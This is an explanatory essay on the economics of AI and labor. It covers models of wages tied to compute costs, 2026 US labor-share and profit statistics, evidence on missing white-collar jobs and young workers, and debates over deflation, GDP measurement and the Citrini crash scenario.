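### Wages tied to the price of compute

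Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what this logic would mean for a whole economy. (He has been on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, since May 2025.) He assumes that AI can in principle do every kind of work with enough compute, and that the world's compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

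Bottlenecks could protect workers for a time. If AI does all of a lawyer's drafting but cannot appear in court, court appearances limit how many cases she can take, and her time there becomes more valuable. Trammell and Patel accept that labor's share could even rise while people remain a bottleneck for important goods. Restrepo answers that this same value makes bottlenecks worth automating. If drafting expanded forever while court appearances stayed fixed, it would eventually be worth spending a vast amount of compute to automate court appearances. AI would end up doing all the bottleneck work, with or without people alongside it, rather than leaving people a separate specialty, and its costs would set the price of that work.

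Once that happens, a worker in bottleneck work earns the value of the compute that could replace her, just as an hour on the phone was worth half an hour of GPU time. People who still do supplementary work earn less than this, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work too. Either way, wages stop rising with the economy, and almost all the gains from growth go to the owners of compute.

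Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all computers. But he cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54. Once computers had ten times the computing power of all people, labor's share could be at most one-eleventh, or 9%, and it would keep shrinking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10^18, the upper estimate for a single brain, as the figure for all human brains combined, which would mean that computers had caught up with humanity by 2007.

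Restrepo also proves that, in his model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If the economy is efficient and they do not move there, they must be contributing at least as much where they are as they would there.

The proof depends on two assumptions, both doubtful in practice. One is that a small group can produce as much per person as a large one, though a village that cut itself off would struggle to make its own antibiotics. The other is that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Real workers also need land, energy, buildings and tools, and people in the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for them. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that workers could be outbid and left with what they can earn with their bare hands.

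Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if other inputs are scarce. He replies that AI would also expand the supply of things like energy, and that combined income from wages and land would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But many people own no land, and higher rents would make them poorer. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to live on at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are guesses about wages only, and people could still live well on investments or public benefits.

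Even if total wages rise, some workers can lose heavily. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of compute holds back automation, pay changes gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and AI improves in sudden leaps, pay rises and falls suddenly. Workers whose skills AI still lacks can earn a large premium, which disappears when AI learns the last task that only they could do. Lichtenberg compares this premium to the pay of data center construction workers, who earn about $81,800 a year, some 32% more than workers on other construction sites.

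### When wages could collapse

Korinek and Suh's model includes the machines people already work with, and wages in it can fall a long way. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks, and the displaced workers move into the remaining ones. At first this can raise wages, because the economy becomes more productive and people are still scarce. But once machines can do enough of the work, so many people compete for the rest that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

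The point at which labor stops being scarce depends on how much capital there is per worker. At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do about 61% of tasks, and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. If nobody added capital, labor would stop being scarce when machines could do 82% of tasks (4.6 divided by 5.6). With twice as much capital, the figure would be 90%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which frees up workers, and investment, which makes them scarce again.

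If all capital goes to automation, the wage falls to what a person can produce without machines, which is about 64% below the starting wage on the paper's numbers. Capital then earns about three times as much per unit as at the start, so using it to make workers more productive is no longer profitable. Restrepo's proof doesn't rule this out, though it seems to. His economy before AGI has no machines, so his guarantee covers only what people could produce without them.

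| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slower progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

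After the collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat.

These results depend heavily on whether machines remain unable to do some tasks, which Korinek and Suh assume in some scenarios and rule out in others. When they assume AI also speeds up research, all incomes rise, including wages. When they add a natural resource in fixed supply that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor loses its scarcity after 25.

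*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by Anthropic's research institute, covers only the years to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, labor's share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. With that smaller share, output would have to be a third higher to keep total wages from falling. At the scenario's 2030 growth rate of 15% a year, that would take just over two years, so total wages could recover quickly while many individuals were still out of work. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point.

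### Customers who prefer people

People might also keep some jobs because others want a person to do them, even if machines can do them better. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can technically do everything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* argues separately that some tasks may need human moral judgment.

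Restrepo thinks that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether parents would refuse a better AI doctor for their sick child because it was not human. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for things that people value because of who made them.

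Imas reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. On Patel's show he said that exclusivity made no difference to the AI prints, a stronger claim than his written figures support. The experiment also covered only art, and most spending goes to things whose maker the buyer never thinks about.

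Imas expects that to change as people get richer. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2% are now, because people can eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things. He argues that AI will make standard goods so cheap that spending will move to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for human involvement. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers in this sector. In American survey data, the richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for things like restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas claims only that labor's share will not fall to zero, not that it will hold steady.

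Even a mild preference for people could have a large effect on spending. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a person whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the amount of machine-made goods she has and L is the amount of human services. She can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human services. With one unit of each, about 9% of her spending goes to human services. If machine-made goods increase while human services stay at one unit, that share rises to 52% at five units of machine-made goods and 99% at ten. By then she has nearly everything she could want from machines, so another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to her.

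Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero, mainly because he doubts that people will run out of things to want from machines. He compares Imas to a Mongolian economist in 1400 who foresees automation and predicts that people will soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

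Customers' time is another limit, because human services take time to enjoy. Trammell thinks rich people who preferred driverless taxis would not ride with a human driver even for free. Much of this depends on how much extra customers would pay to keep a person involved, and Imas says economists lack the data to know.

A strong preference for human workers protects their bargaining power more directly than it protects their share of national income. If a clinic's patients insist on a human therapist, the clinic cannot threaten to replace her with a machine. It can still hire another therapist in her place, and many more people may want her job if other occupations have shrunk.

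## What the figures show about pay, profits and jobs

Economists disagree about whether AI will shrink labor's share of income. That share was already falling in the United States before ChatGPT, and it fell further in 2026. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

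### The lowest share since 1929

The figure comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which adds up all the income people and companies earn by producing things in the country. This total, called gross domestic income, in principle equals GDP, because every dollar spent on output is income for somebody. But the BEA estimates the two from different data, so they never quite match. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) uses GDP in its headline instead of gross domestic income, which makes little difference to the number.

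The annual figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* begin in 1929, and that year was itself below half.

| Period | Employees' pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1945 | 56.4% |
| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2012 | 52.3% |
| 2019 | 53.3% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

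Labor's share is probably lower in 2026 than it was in 1929, although the figures for the two years are similar. Far more Americans ran their own farms and shops in 1929, and the BEA doesn't count their earnings as employees' pay. If it added the value of such owners' work in both years, the 1929 figure would rise by more.

A second official measure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labor's share of output in nonfarm businesses at 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, had reported a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter. The BLS then revised its figures from 2021 onward, and its indexes now imply about 53.4% for that quarter. The next revision is due on December 8, so a tenth of a point either way means little.

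Labor's share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the dollar value of what people produce in an hour. According to the BLS data, output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter and the prices of that output rose 4.1%, so an hour's work brought in about 6.3% more. Hourly pay and benefits rose only 4.5%. As a result, labor's share fell from about 53.9% to 53.0%, although pay still grew 1.0% faster than consumer prices.

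Most of that decline happened in the second quarter, when businesses' prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and hourly pay at 4.0%. Productivity grew at 2.1%, close to its average since 1947. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity should have grown much faster. Rapid price increases better explain that quarter's decline.

### Why the measures differ

| | BEA | BLS |
|---|---|---|
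| Coverage | Whole economy | Nonfarm businesses, about 76% of GDP |
| Work of the self-employed | Not counted as pay | Estimated from employees' hourly pay |
| Homes people own and live in | Included | Excluded |
| Government and nonprofits | Included | Excluded |
| Depreciation | Included | Included |

Self-employed people's income is the hardest to classify because it pays for both their work and their equipment. If a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours a year and makes $130,000, the BEA counts none of it as employees' pay. The BLS assumes her time is worth what employees earn, so if they cost $45 an hour, it counts $90,000 as labor income and the other $40,000 as capital income.

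Now suppose she incorporates, pays herself a salary of $60,000 and takes the rest as profit. She does the same work for the same money, but $70,000 now looks like income from capital. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, suggests that some of the long decline in labor's share could be an artifact of such relabeling, though he accepts for the sake of argument that the share has fallen.

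Depreciation is the value that machines and buildings lose as they wear out or become obsolete. Both bureaus include it in the total they divide between labor and capital, although nobody can spend it without letting the equipment run down. If $17 of every $100 goes to depreciation and workers get $50, they receive half of gross income but 60% of the remaining $83. The difference matters more as companies buy more GPUs, which lose value much faster than buildings. A boom in data centers can lower labor's share of gross income even if owners are no better off after replacing their chips.

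Housing affects only the BEA's measure. The agency treats homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and hardly any of that imputed rent goes to workers. When rents rise, labor's share falls, even if nothing has changed at any company.

American statistics generally count shares as wages when an employee receives them, and options when she exercises them. If an engineer receives $100,000 of stock that later becomes worth $1 million, only the first $100,000 counts as wages. The other $900,000 is a capital gain, which national income excludes. The official figures can therefore leave out most of what an early employee at a successful AI company made.

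None of these problems eliminates the recent decline. The two measures treat housing and the self-employed differently, yet since 2017 the BEA's has fallen 3.8 points and the BLS's about 3.5.

### Where the money went

Profits have grown quickly. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) puts corporate earnings at an annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter, up 23% from a year earlier, while GDP grew 6% before adjustment for inflation. Earnings rose from about 11.5% of GDP to 13.37% over that year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that profits from current production rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second, the quarter of the price surge.

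Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, objects that what workers lose does not automatically go to shareholders. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, she compared the first quarters of 2015 and 2026:

| Type of income | Growth, 2015 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Dividends and interest | 52% |
| Taxes on production and imports, including tariffs | 87% |
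| Rental income | 92% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Long is right that governments and homeowners also gained, but her treatment of profits is less convincing. She leaves out the profits that companies kept, on the grounds that they can pay for research and new equipment. But those profits still belong to shareholders, even if they receive the money later, and normally make the shares worth more. Her data also stop before the two quarters in which profits rose by $590 billion. Over the latest year, corporate earnings rose by nearly 2% of GDP, more than the 1.3 points that employees' share has lost since 2025.

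### The decline before ChatGPT

On the BEA's measure, about 70% of the decline in labor's share since 2000 came before the current kind of AI was in wide use (ChatGPT came out in November 2022). The share fell 4.9 points between 2000 and 2022 and another 2.1 points by the third quarter of 2026.

The share has recently fallen by about half a point a year, more than twice the average pace for 2000 to 2022. But it has fallen faster before, by 3 points in the four years after 2008 and by 2.9 points between 2020 and 2022.

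*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the decline after the pandemic with earlier ones. In earlier business cycles, labor's share typically jumped in a recession, because companies' income fell faster than their payrolls, and then declined during the recovery. The economists found much the same after 2020. Practically all of the decline took place within industries, as it had in the two previous recessions, rather than through a shift toward industries that employ few people for their size. They concluded that there was little evidence of a new pattern, but they published this in June, before the record lows of the second and third quarters.

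Economists have several explanations for the longer decline, and each has a weakness.

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, attributed about half of the worldwide decline in labor's share of income since 1980 to the falling price of computers and other equipment, which led companies to use more of it in place of workers. This explanation holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, and most estimates are lower.

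**Dominant firms.** Suppose one retailer pays 70% of its income to workers and a more efficient rival pays 40%. If they are the same size, labor's share of their combined income is 55%. If the rival grows to four-fifths of the market, labor's share falls to 46%, though neither company has cut anybody's pay. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. It fits the New York Fed's results well, because a shift from one retailer to another happens within a single industry. Large firms may also use their position to raise prices, which would increase profits without a change in technology.

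**Trade.** When a company moves its assembly work abroad, it keeps the design, the brand and the profits at home, so labor's share of its American income falls. The timing fits, since labor's share fell steeply in the 2000s, when imports from China grew rapidly. But Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor's share had fallen in China too, which is hard to explain if trade simply moved labor income there.

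**Weaker unions** are among the reasons for high profits that Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, gave in EconoTimes, along with dominant companies, tariffs, lower taxes and lower interest costs. GDN Online also cited unions and globalization in its report on the second-quarter record. Unions probably matter, but this explanation fits the timing worst of the four. American unions shrank for decades after the mid-1950s, yet employees' share was higher in 1992 (57.3%) than in 1955 (54.5%).

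These causes can reinforce each other, and nobody has separated them cleanly. All of them were at work before chatbots could do office writing. In S&P Global (2026), the economist James Knightley said workers had received less of the rewards from growth for 25 years, while more had gone to profits and to wealthy households that own stocks.

### The missing white-collar jobs

AI's effects might appear in employment before they appear in national income. The largest recent estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

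The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend line for white-collar employment to 2026. The line reaches about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers stressed that the shortfall came from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off.

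Less than half of the gap is therefore an actual loss of jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added since April 2023 if employment had followed the trend line, so that figure depends heavily on the line's slope. If the trend in white-collar employment were half a percentage point a year lower, the difference over seven years would cut the gap by more than 1.1 million jobs.

The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Employment started to fall from its April 2023 level five months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganized their offices around it. The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Both hit white-collar employers hard, especially technology companies.

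Their data on job postings are more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was between 3% and 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. This comparison rules out causes that affected all industries equally, but not those that mainly affected the industries that adopted AI.

RAISE US launched in June 2026 with money from two dozen large companies and philanthropies to help workers train for an economy with AI, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Because it offers retraining, it has some reason to emphasize a shortage of jobs that retraining might solve, though that is no reason to reject its numbers.

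### Young workers and the mix of occupations

The best evidence that AI has reduced employment is for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to the least exposed ones. A revised version in November 2025 raised the figure to 16%. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

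Higher interest rates might hurt companies that happen to employ many young programmers. The study accounts for this better than a trend line can by comparing workers within the same company in the same month, which cancels out anything that affects the whole company. It also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, not in those where they mostly use it to assist with them.

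The comparison cannot rule out every cause other than AI. A company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 might stop hiring them but keep its junior accountants, even if AI had no effect. ADP's customers are also not a random sample of employers.

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab looked for a much broader change, a shift in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release, and did not find one. Their index is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. If 30 of 100 workers are clerks and 70 are nurses, and later 25 are clerks and 75 are nurses, the index is 5. By this measure, the mix had changed only about a percentage point more than in the early years of the internet, and it had begun to change faster in 2021, before ChatGPT.

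The Yale and Stanford results can both be true. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 1.5% of the workforce. If 13% of them move to other work, the Yale index changes by only 0.2 points. A change that small would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation in a household survey, though it would matter a great deal to new computer science graduates.

Another result seems to contradict the Stanford study more directly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* cited Stanford researchers who found that unemployment had risen since 2023 mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. The same article reported that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up more than 18% in a year, while openings overall were down 4.3%. (By then, in May, Altman himself was saying he had expected more damage to entry-level office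 jobs.)

Part of this conflict arises because statisticians assign unemployed people to the sector of their last job. A graduate who never finds a first job as a programmer isn't counted as unemployed in that sector, and if she takes a café job and then loses it, she is counted under hospitality. If AI mainly reduces hiring, unemployment by sector is a poor measure of its effect. The increase in openings for engineers is harder to dismiss, though an employer can advertise for experienced engineers while turning away beginners.

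New occupations cause an error in the other direction. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard statistics do not reliably capture jobs that new technologies create. Some of the missing white-collar workers may have jobs that existing job categories do not yet describe.

Azar and colleagues, who found the damage in pay and not in employment, agree with the Stanford researchers that junior workers have fared worst.

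### How many layoffs are about AI

Altman complained at the summit that almost every company making layoffs blames AI. As Lichtenberg noted, he had recently accused some companies of AI washing. In those February 2026 remarks, Altman also said that AI was really displacing some workers and that he did not know the proportions.

"Almost every company" was an exaggeration, at least for the previous year. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them, counted about 1.2 million American cuts in 2025. Employers blamed AI for about 55,000, less than 5%. The well-known technology companies that mentioned AI received far more attention than other employers.

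Even the 55,000 figure relies on what employers chose to say, so the true number could be higher or lower. One chief executive may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company efficient rather than that sales are weak. Another may avoid mentioning AI because it angers employees and customers.

It also depends on what counts as a layoff caused by AI. In the clearest case, a system does work that an employee used to do. But a company may also cut staff because managers expect, sometimes wrongly, that AI will do the work later, or because it needs money to pay for AI. Axios reported that Meta let nearly 8,000 people go after projecting at least $125 billion of spending on AI for the year, and quoted Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, as saying that layoffs can offset such costs. But even if each of those employees cost Meta $400,000 a year, the company would save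 about $3.2 billion, under 3% of the spending.

AI washing is a reason to distrust press releases, but it isn't evidence that AI has had no effect on workers. The Burning Glass researchers and the Stanford study both point to people whom companies never hired, and companies don't have to announce hires they don't make.

### How much AI could account for

Suppose AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, each worth $120,000 a year in pay and benefits, and none of the people affected found other work. The lost pay would be $180 billion a year, or about 0.5% of national income. Employees' share of that income has fallen by 2.1 points since 2022, so even under these extreme assumptions, the missing jobs would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

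Lower pay could reduce labor's share as much as missing jobs. Azar and colleagues estimated a relative fall in pay of 4.9%. If AI had cut pay by that much in jobs that account for a quarter of all compensation, labor's share would be about 0.6 points lower. Together, the two effects would explain roughly half of the decline since 2022 and none of the larger decline before it. The real effect is probably smaller, because both assumptions are generous and the price surge of 2026 explains some of the same decline.

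AI could also lower labor's share of national income without replacing any workers. Companies that sell chips and computing power have earned enormous profits from the AI boom with relatively few employees, and their customers' GPUs add to depreciation. The profits and the depreciation both reduce the share that goes to workers.

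## Abundance, falling prices and intelligence sold by the meter

Altman's other reason for saying that capitalism is changing, given in the quotation about scarcity and abundance, is broader than his remark about GPUs. If intelligence became so plentiful that nobody had to ration it, many rules about prices and pay might stop making sense, even if workers still had bargaining power.

### What would stay scarce

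Economists call a good scarce when people would want more than the available amount if it were free. Bread is scarce even in a full bakery, because it would run out if nobody had to pay for it. So AI could produce an enormous amount of thinking without ending scarcity, and the things AI runs on are scarce too.

Memory chips are the clearest case in 2026. According to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available capacity. Its forecasts imply that the average smartphone price will rise from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027, with increases of 28.7% in the first year and 16.5% in the second. Buyers of cheap phones lose the most, as IDC expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It expects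 no relief until the second half of 2028. These forecasts change. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a steeper fall in 2026 shipments than the 14% IDC expects now. But the effort to make intelligence abundant has clearly raised the price of phones, which many people use to reach it.

Data centers also need electricity and land. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a short essay by the economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution, suggests that regions with energy and data centers could become much richer, while people elsewhere are too slow to move there. Status stays scarce because only one person can come first. Human attention also stays scarce. An applicant can use AI to send a thousand job applications, but employers have no more time to read them.

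Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, went further than Altman. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, quotes him asking why anyone would focus on efficiency if "extreme abundance" removed the need for it. But as long as data centers and phones compete for chips, wasting chips in data centers leaves fewer for phones. Altman does care about efficiency. In Rev's transcript, he said he was "hoping for a miracle" in how much AI can do per watt, because demand was growing faster than power plants.

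Societies also have some experience with abundance. In 1933 the American government began paying farmers to leave land idle, because crops were so plentiful that farmers couldn't live on what they sold for. Digital copying made songs almost free to reproduce, but musicians still earned some money through copyright law and subscriptions. In both cases abundance ruined the incomes of people who sold the abundant thing. A worker competing with a GPU faces much the same problem, so the quotation Altman remembered, that almost nothing people have learned will help, is an exaggeration.

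### Whether GDP could fall while life improves

At the summit, Altman suggested that GDP could fall while life improved, but he meant only GDP "in the way we currently measure it". He had been blunter in a talk with Khosla in Delhi, where he said GDP would be "a terrible metric because AI is so deflationary," according to TelecomLive's *GDP ill-suited for the age of AI, Sam Altman tells Vinod Khosla*.

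Nominal GDP adds up what a country produces at the prices people paid. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so it measures quantities. Newspapers usually mean real GDP when they report growth.

Suppose AI cuts the price of a legal letter from $400 to $4, and the people of a small town buy 200 a year instead of 10. Their other purchases, which total $96,000, don't change.

| | Before | After | Change |
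|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 10 | 200 | 20 times as many |
| Spending on letters | $4,000 | $800 | −80% |
| Nominal GDP | $100,000 | $96,800 | −3.2% |
| Real GDP, at the old prices | $100,000 | $176,000 | +76% |
| Real GDP, at the new prices | $96,040 | $96,800 | +0.8% |

In this example, Altman's claim is true of nominal GDP but not of real GDP. Real GDP growth depends heavily on which prices are used, because a letter counts for a hundred times as much at the old price as at the new one. The Bureau of Economic Analysis multiplies the growth factors calculated at old and new prices and takes the square root, which here gives growth of 33%. Real GDP doesn't fall under any method, because the town produces at least as much of everything as before.

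Even the fall in nominal GDP isn't certain. If the town had bought more than 1,000 letters, it would have spent more on them than before. Its residents also now have $3,200 left over, and if they spend it on restaurant meals, nominal GDP stays at $100,000. For nominal GDP to fall year after year, people would have to keep reducing their total spending, and the central bank would have to let them. So far, American nominal GDP and prices have both kept rising.

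Measured real GDP could still fall if statisticians missed the drop in price. They might treat the AI's letter as a new product rather than a cheaper version of the lawyer's. Their price index would then stay the same, so they would count the drop in spending as a drop in output, and real GDP would appear to shrink by 3.2%.

Such mistakes are easy to make with AI, because its quality keeps changing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) notes that statisticians must estimate a model's quality from test scores, which become uninformative once models approach full marks. It cites an OECD index in which AI prices, adjusted for quality, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. Altman told the summit that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in 16 months. His example covers one kind of problem and a later period, so both figures could be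 right. But if an AI company's revenue stayed constant, its output would have grown about fivefold by the OECD's figure and about a thousandfold by Altman's.

*AI oversight is difficult*, from the newsletter Import AI, reports an estimate that American AI output was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing 27-fold (2,600%) a year after adjustment for quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives two reasons for such rapid growth: computing capacity more than tripled each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds. Together these would multiply output at least ninefold. Statisticians who miss most of this will understate real growth, but GDP as a whole would appear to fall only if they missed a great deal in a much larger industry.

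Even with perfect price data, real GDP would fall in one case, when people start doing for themselves what they used to pay others to do. GDP leaves out work people do for their own households. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* repeats the old example of a man who marries his maid, which lowers GDP because her housework is no longer paid. Similarly, if the townspeople write their own letters with a chatbot they already pay for, the lawyers' $4,000 disappears from GDP and no new sale replaces it. This is the best version of Altman's argument, and it doesn't require prices in general to fall.

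More output doesn't guarantee a better life either. If two neighbors in a dispute each send 95 extra letters, real GDP goes up and neither of them gains anything.

### What falling prices do to debts and wages

Cheaper legal letters are no more alarming than cheaper televisions. Deflation is a general fall in prices, and whether it hurts people depends mostly on what happens to their incomes.

A family that earns $100,000 a year might pay $20,000 of it on a fixed-rate mortgage. If prices fall 3% a year because companies have become more productive, and the family's pay stays the same, the family can buy more every year. But if its pay also falls 3% a year, it will earn about $74,000 after ten years. That will buy as many groceries as before, but the mortgage payment will still be $20,000, so it will take 27% of the family's income instead of 20%.

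Deflation also makes new loans expensive. Interest rates can't go far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. If prices fall 3% a year, even an interest-free loan costs the borrower 3% a year in purchasing power. Employers also find it hard to cut pay in dollars, so when their prices fall faster than their productivity rises, they tend to cut jobs.

American prices fell for most of the three decades after the Civil War while the economy grew quickly, so Altman is right that falling prices and better lives can go together. Indebted farmers hated this deflation, because they owed fixed sums and their crops sold for less each year. The gold standard limited how much money the government could create then, but that limit is gone. A "forever deflationary world" would now happen only if central banks failed to stop it or decided not to. Lenders would then gain at the expense of borrowers,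 many of whom are workers with mortgages.

### The Citrini scenario

Seventeen days before the summit, the financial research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028 about how cheap intelligence could wreck the economy. Citrini and its co-author, Alap Shah, called it a scenario, not a prediction. The day after publication, the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points, and the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo might have played a part.

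In the story, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. It saves $15 million, but its former employees have less to spend, so other companies sell less. Those companies protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more people. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down other drivers' pay. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. Labor's share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years, about five times as fast as it has recently been falling in the official figures.

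Citrini calls the problem "Ghost GDP", meaning output that the national accounts record but that never circulates among households. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, objected that this breaks the rules of accounting. Somebody must buy whatever an economy produces, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. The objection is correct about the accounting, but it doesn't rule out Citrini's story, in which companies' spending on data centers keeps output up at first and real GDP falls once households cut back far enough.

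Citadel's points about behavior are stronger. Owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but they still spend or invest it. Rapid automation would also raise the price of compute until people became cheaper for some tasks. The memory shortage makes that limit look realistic. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complained that without an explicit economic model, nobody can tell why Citrini's economy crashes.

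Krugman argued that lower prices would leave other Americans with more to spend, making up for the losers' spending cuts. He thought AI could cause a recession only if the losers carried so much debt that they had to cut spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He found no evidence of that. Citrini, however, had based much of its story on debt, especially the $13 trillion Americans owe on their homes.

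A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*, gives reasons to doubt that the mortgages would fail. In the memo, typical borrowers have put 20% down, and house prices in San Francisco have dropped 11% in a year. A house that cost $1 million would then be worth $890,000 against a loan of at most $800,000, so an owner who lost her job could sell it and repay the bank. Prices would have to fall by more than 20% before the bank was at risk. The reply also argues that the government could print money with little risk of inflation, because prices would be falling and production booming. In another LessWrong discussion, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a commenter answered that what the Federal Reserve can do is very different from what it will do, and that even a 95% chance of getting it right leaves a 5% chance of disaster.

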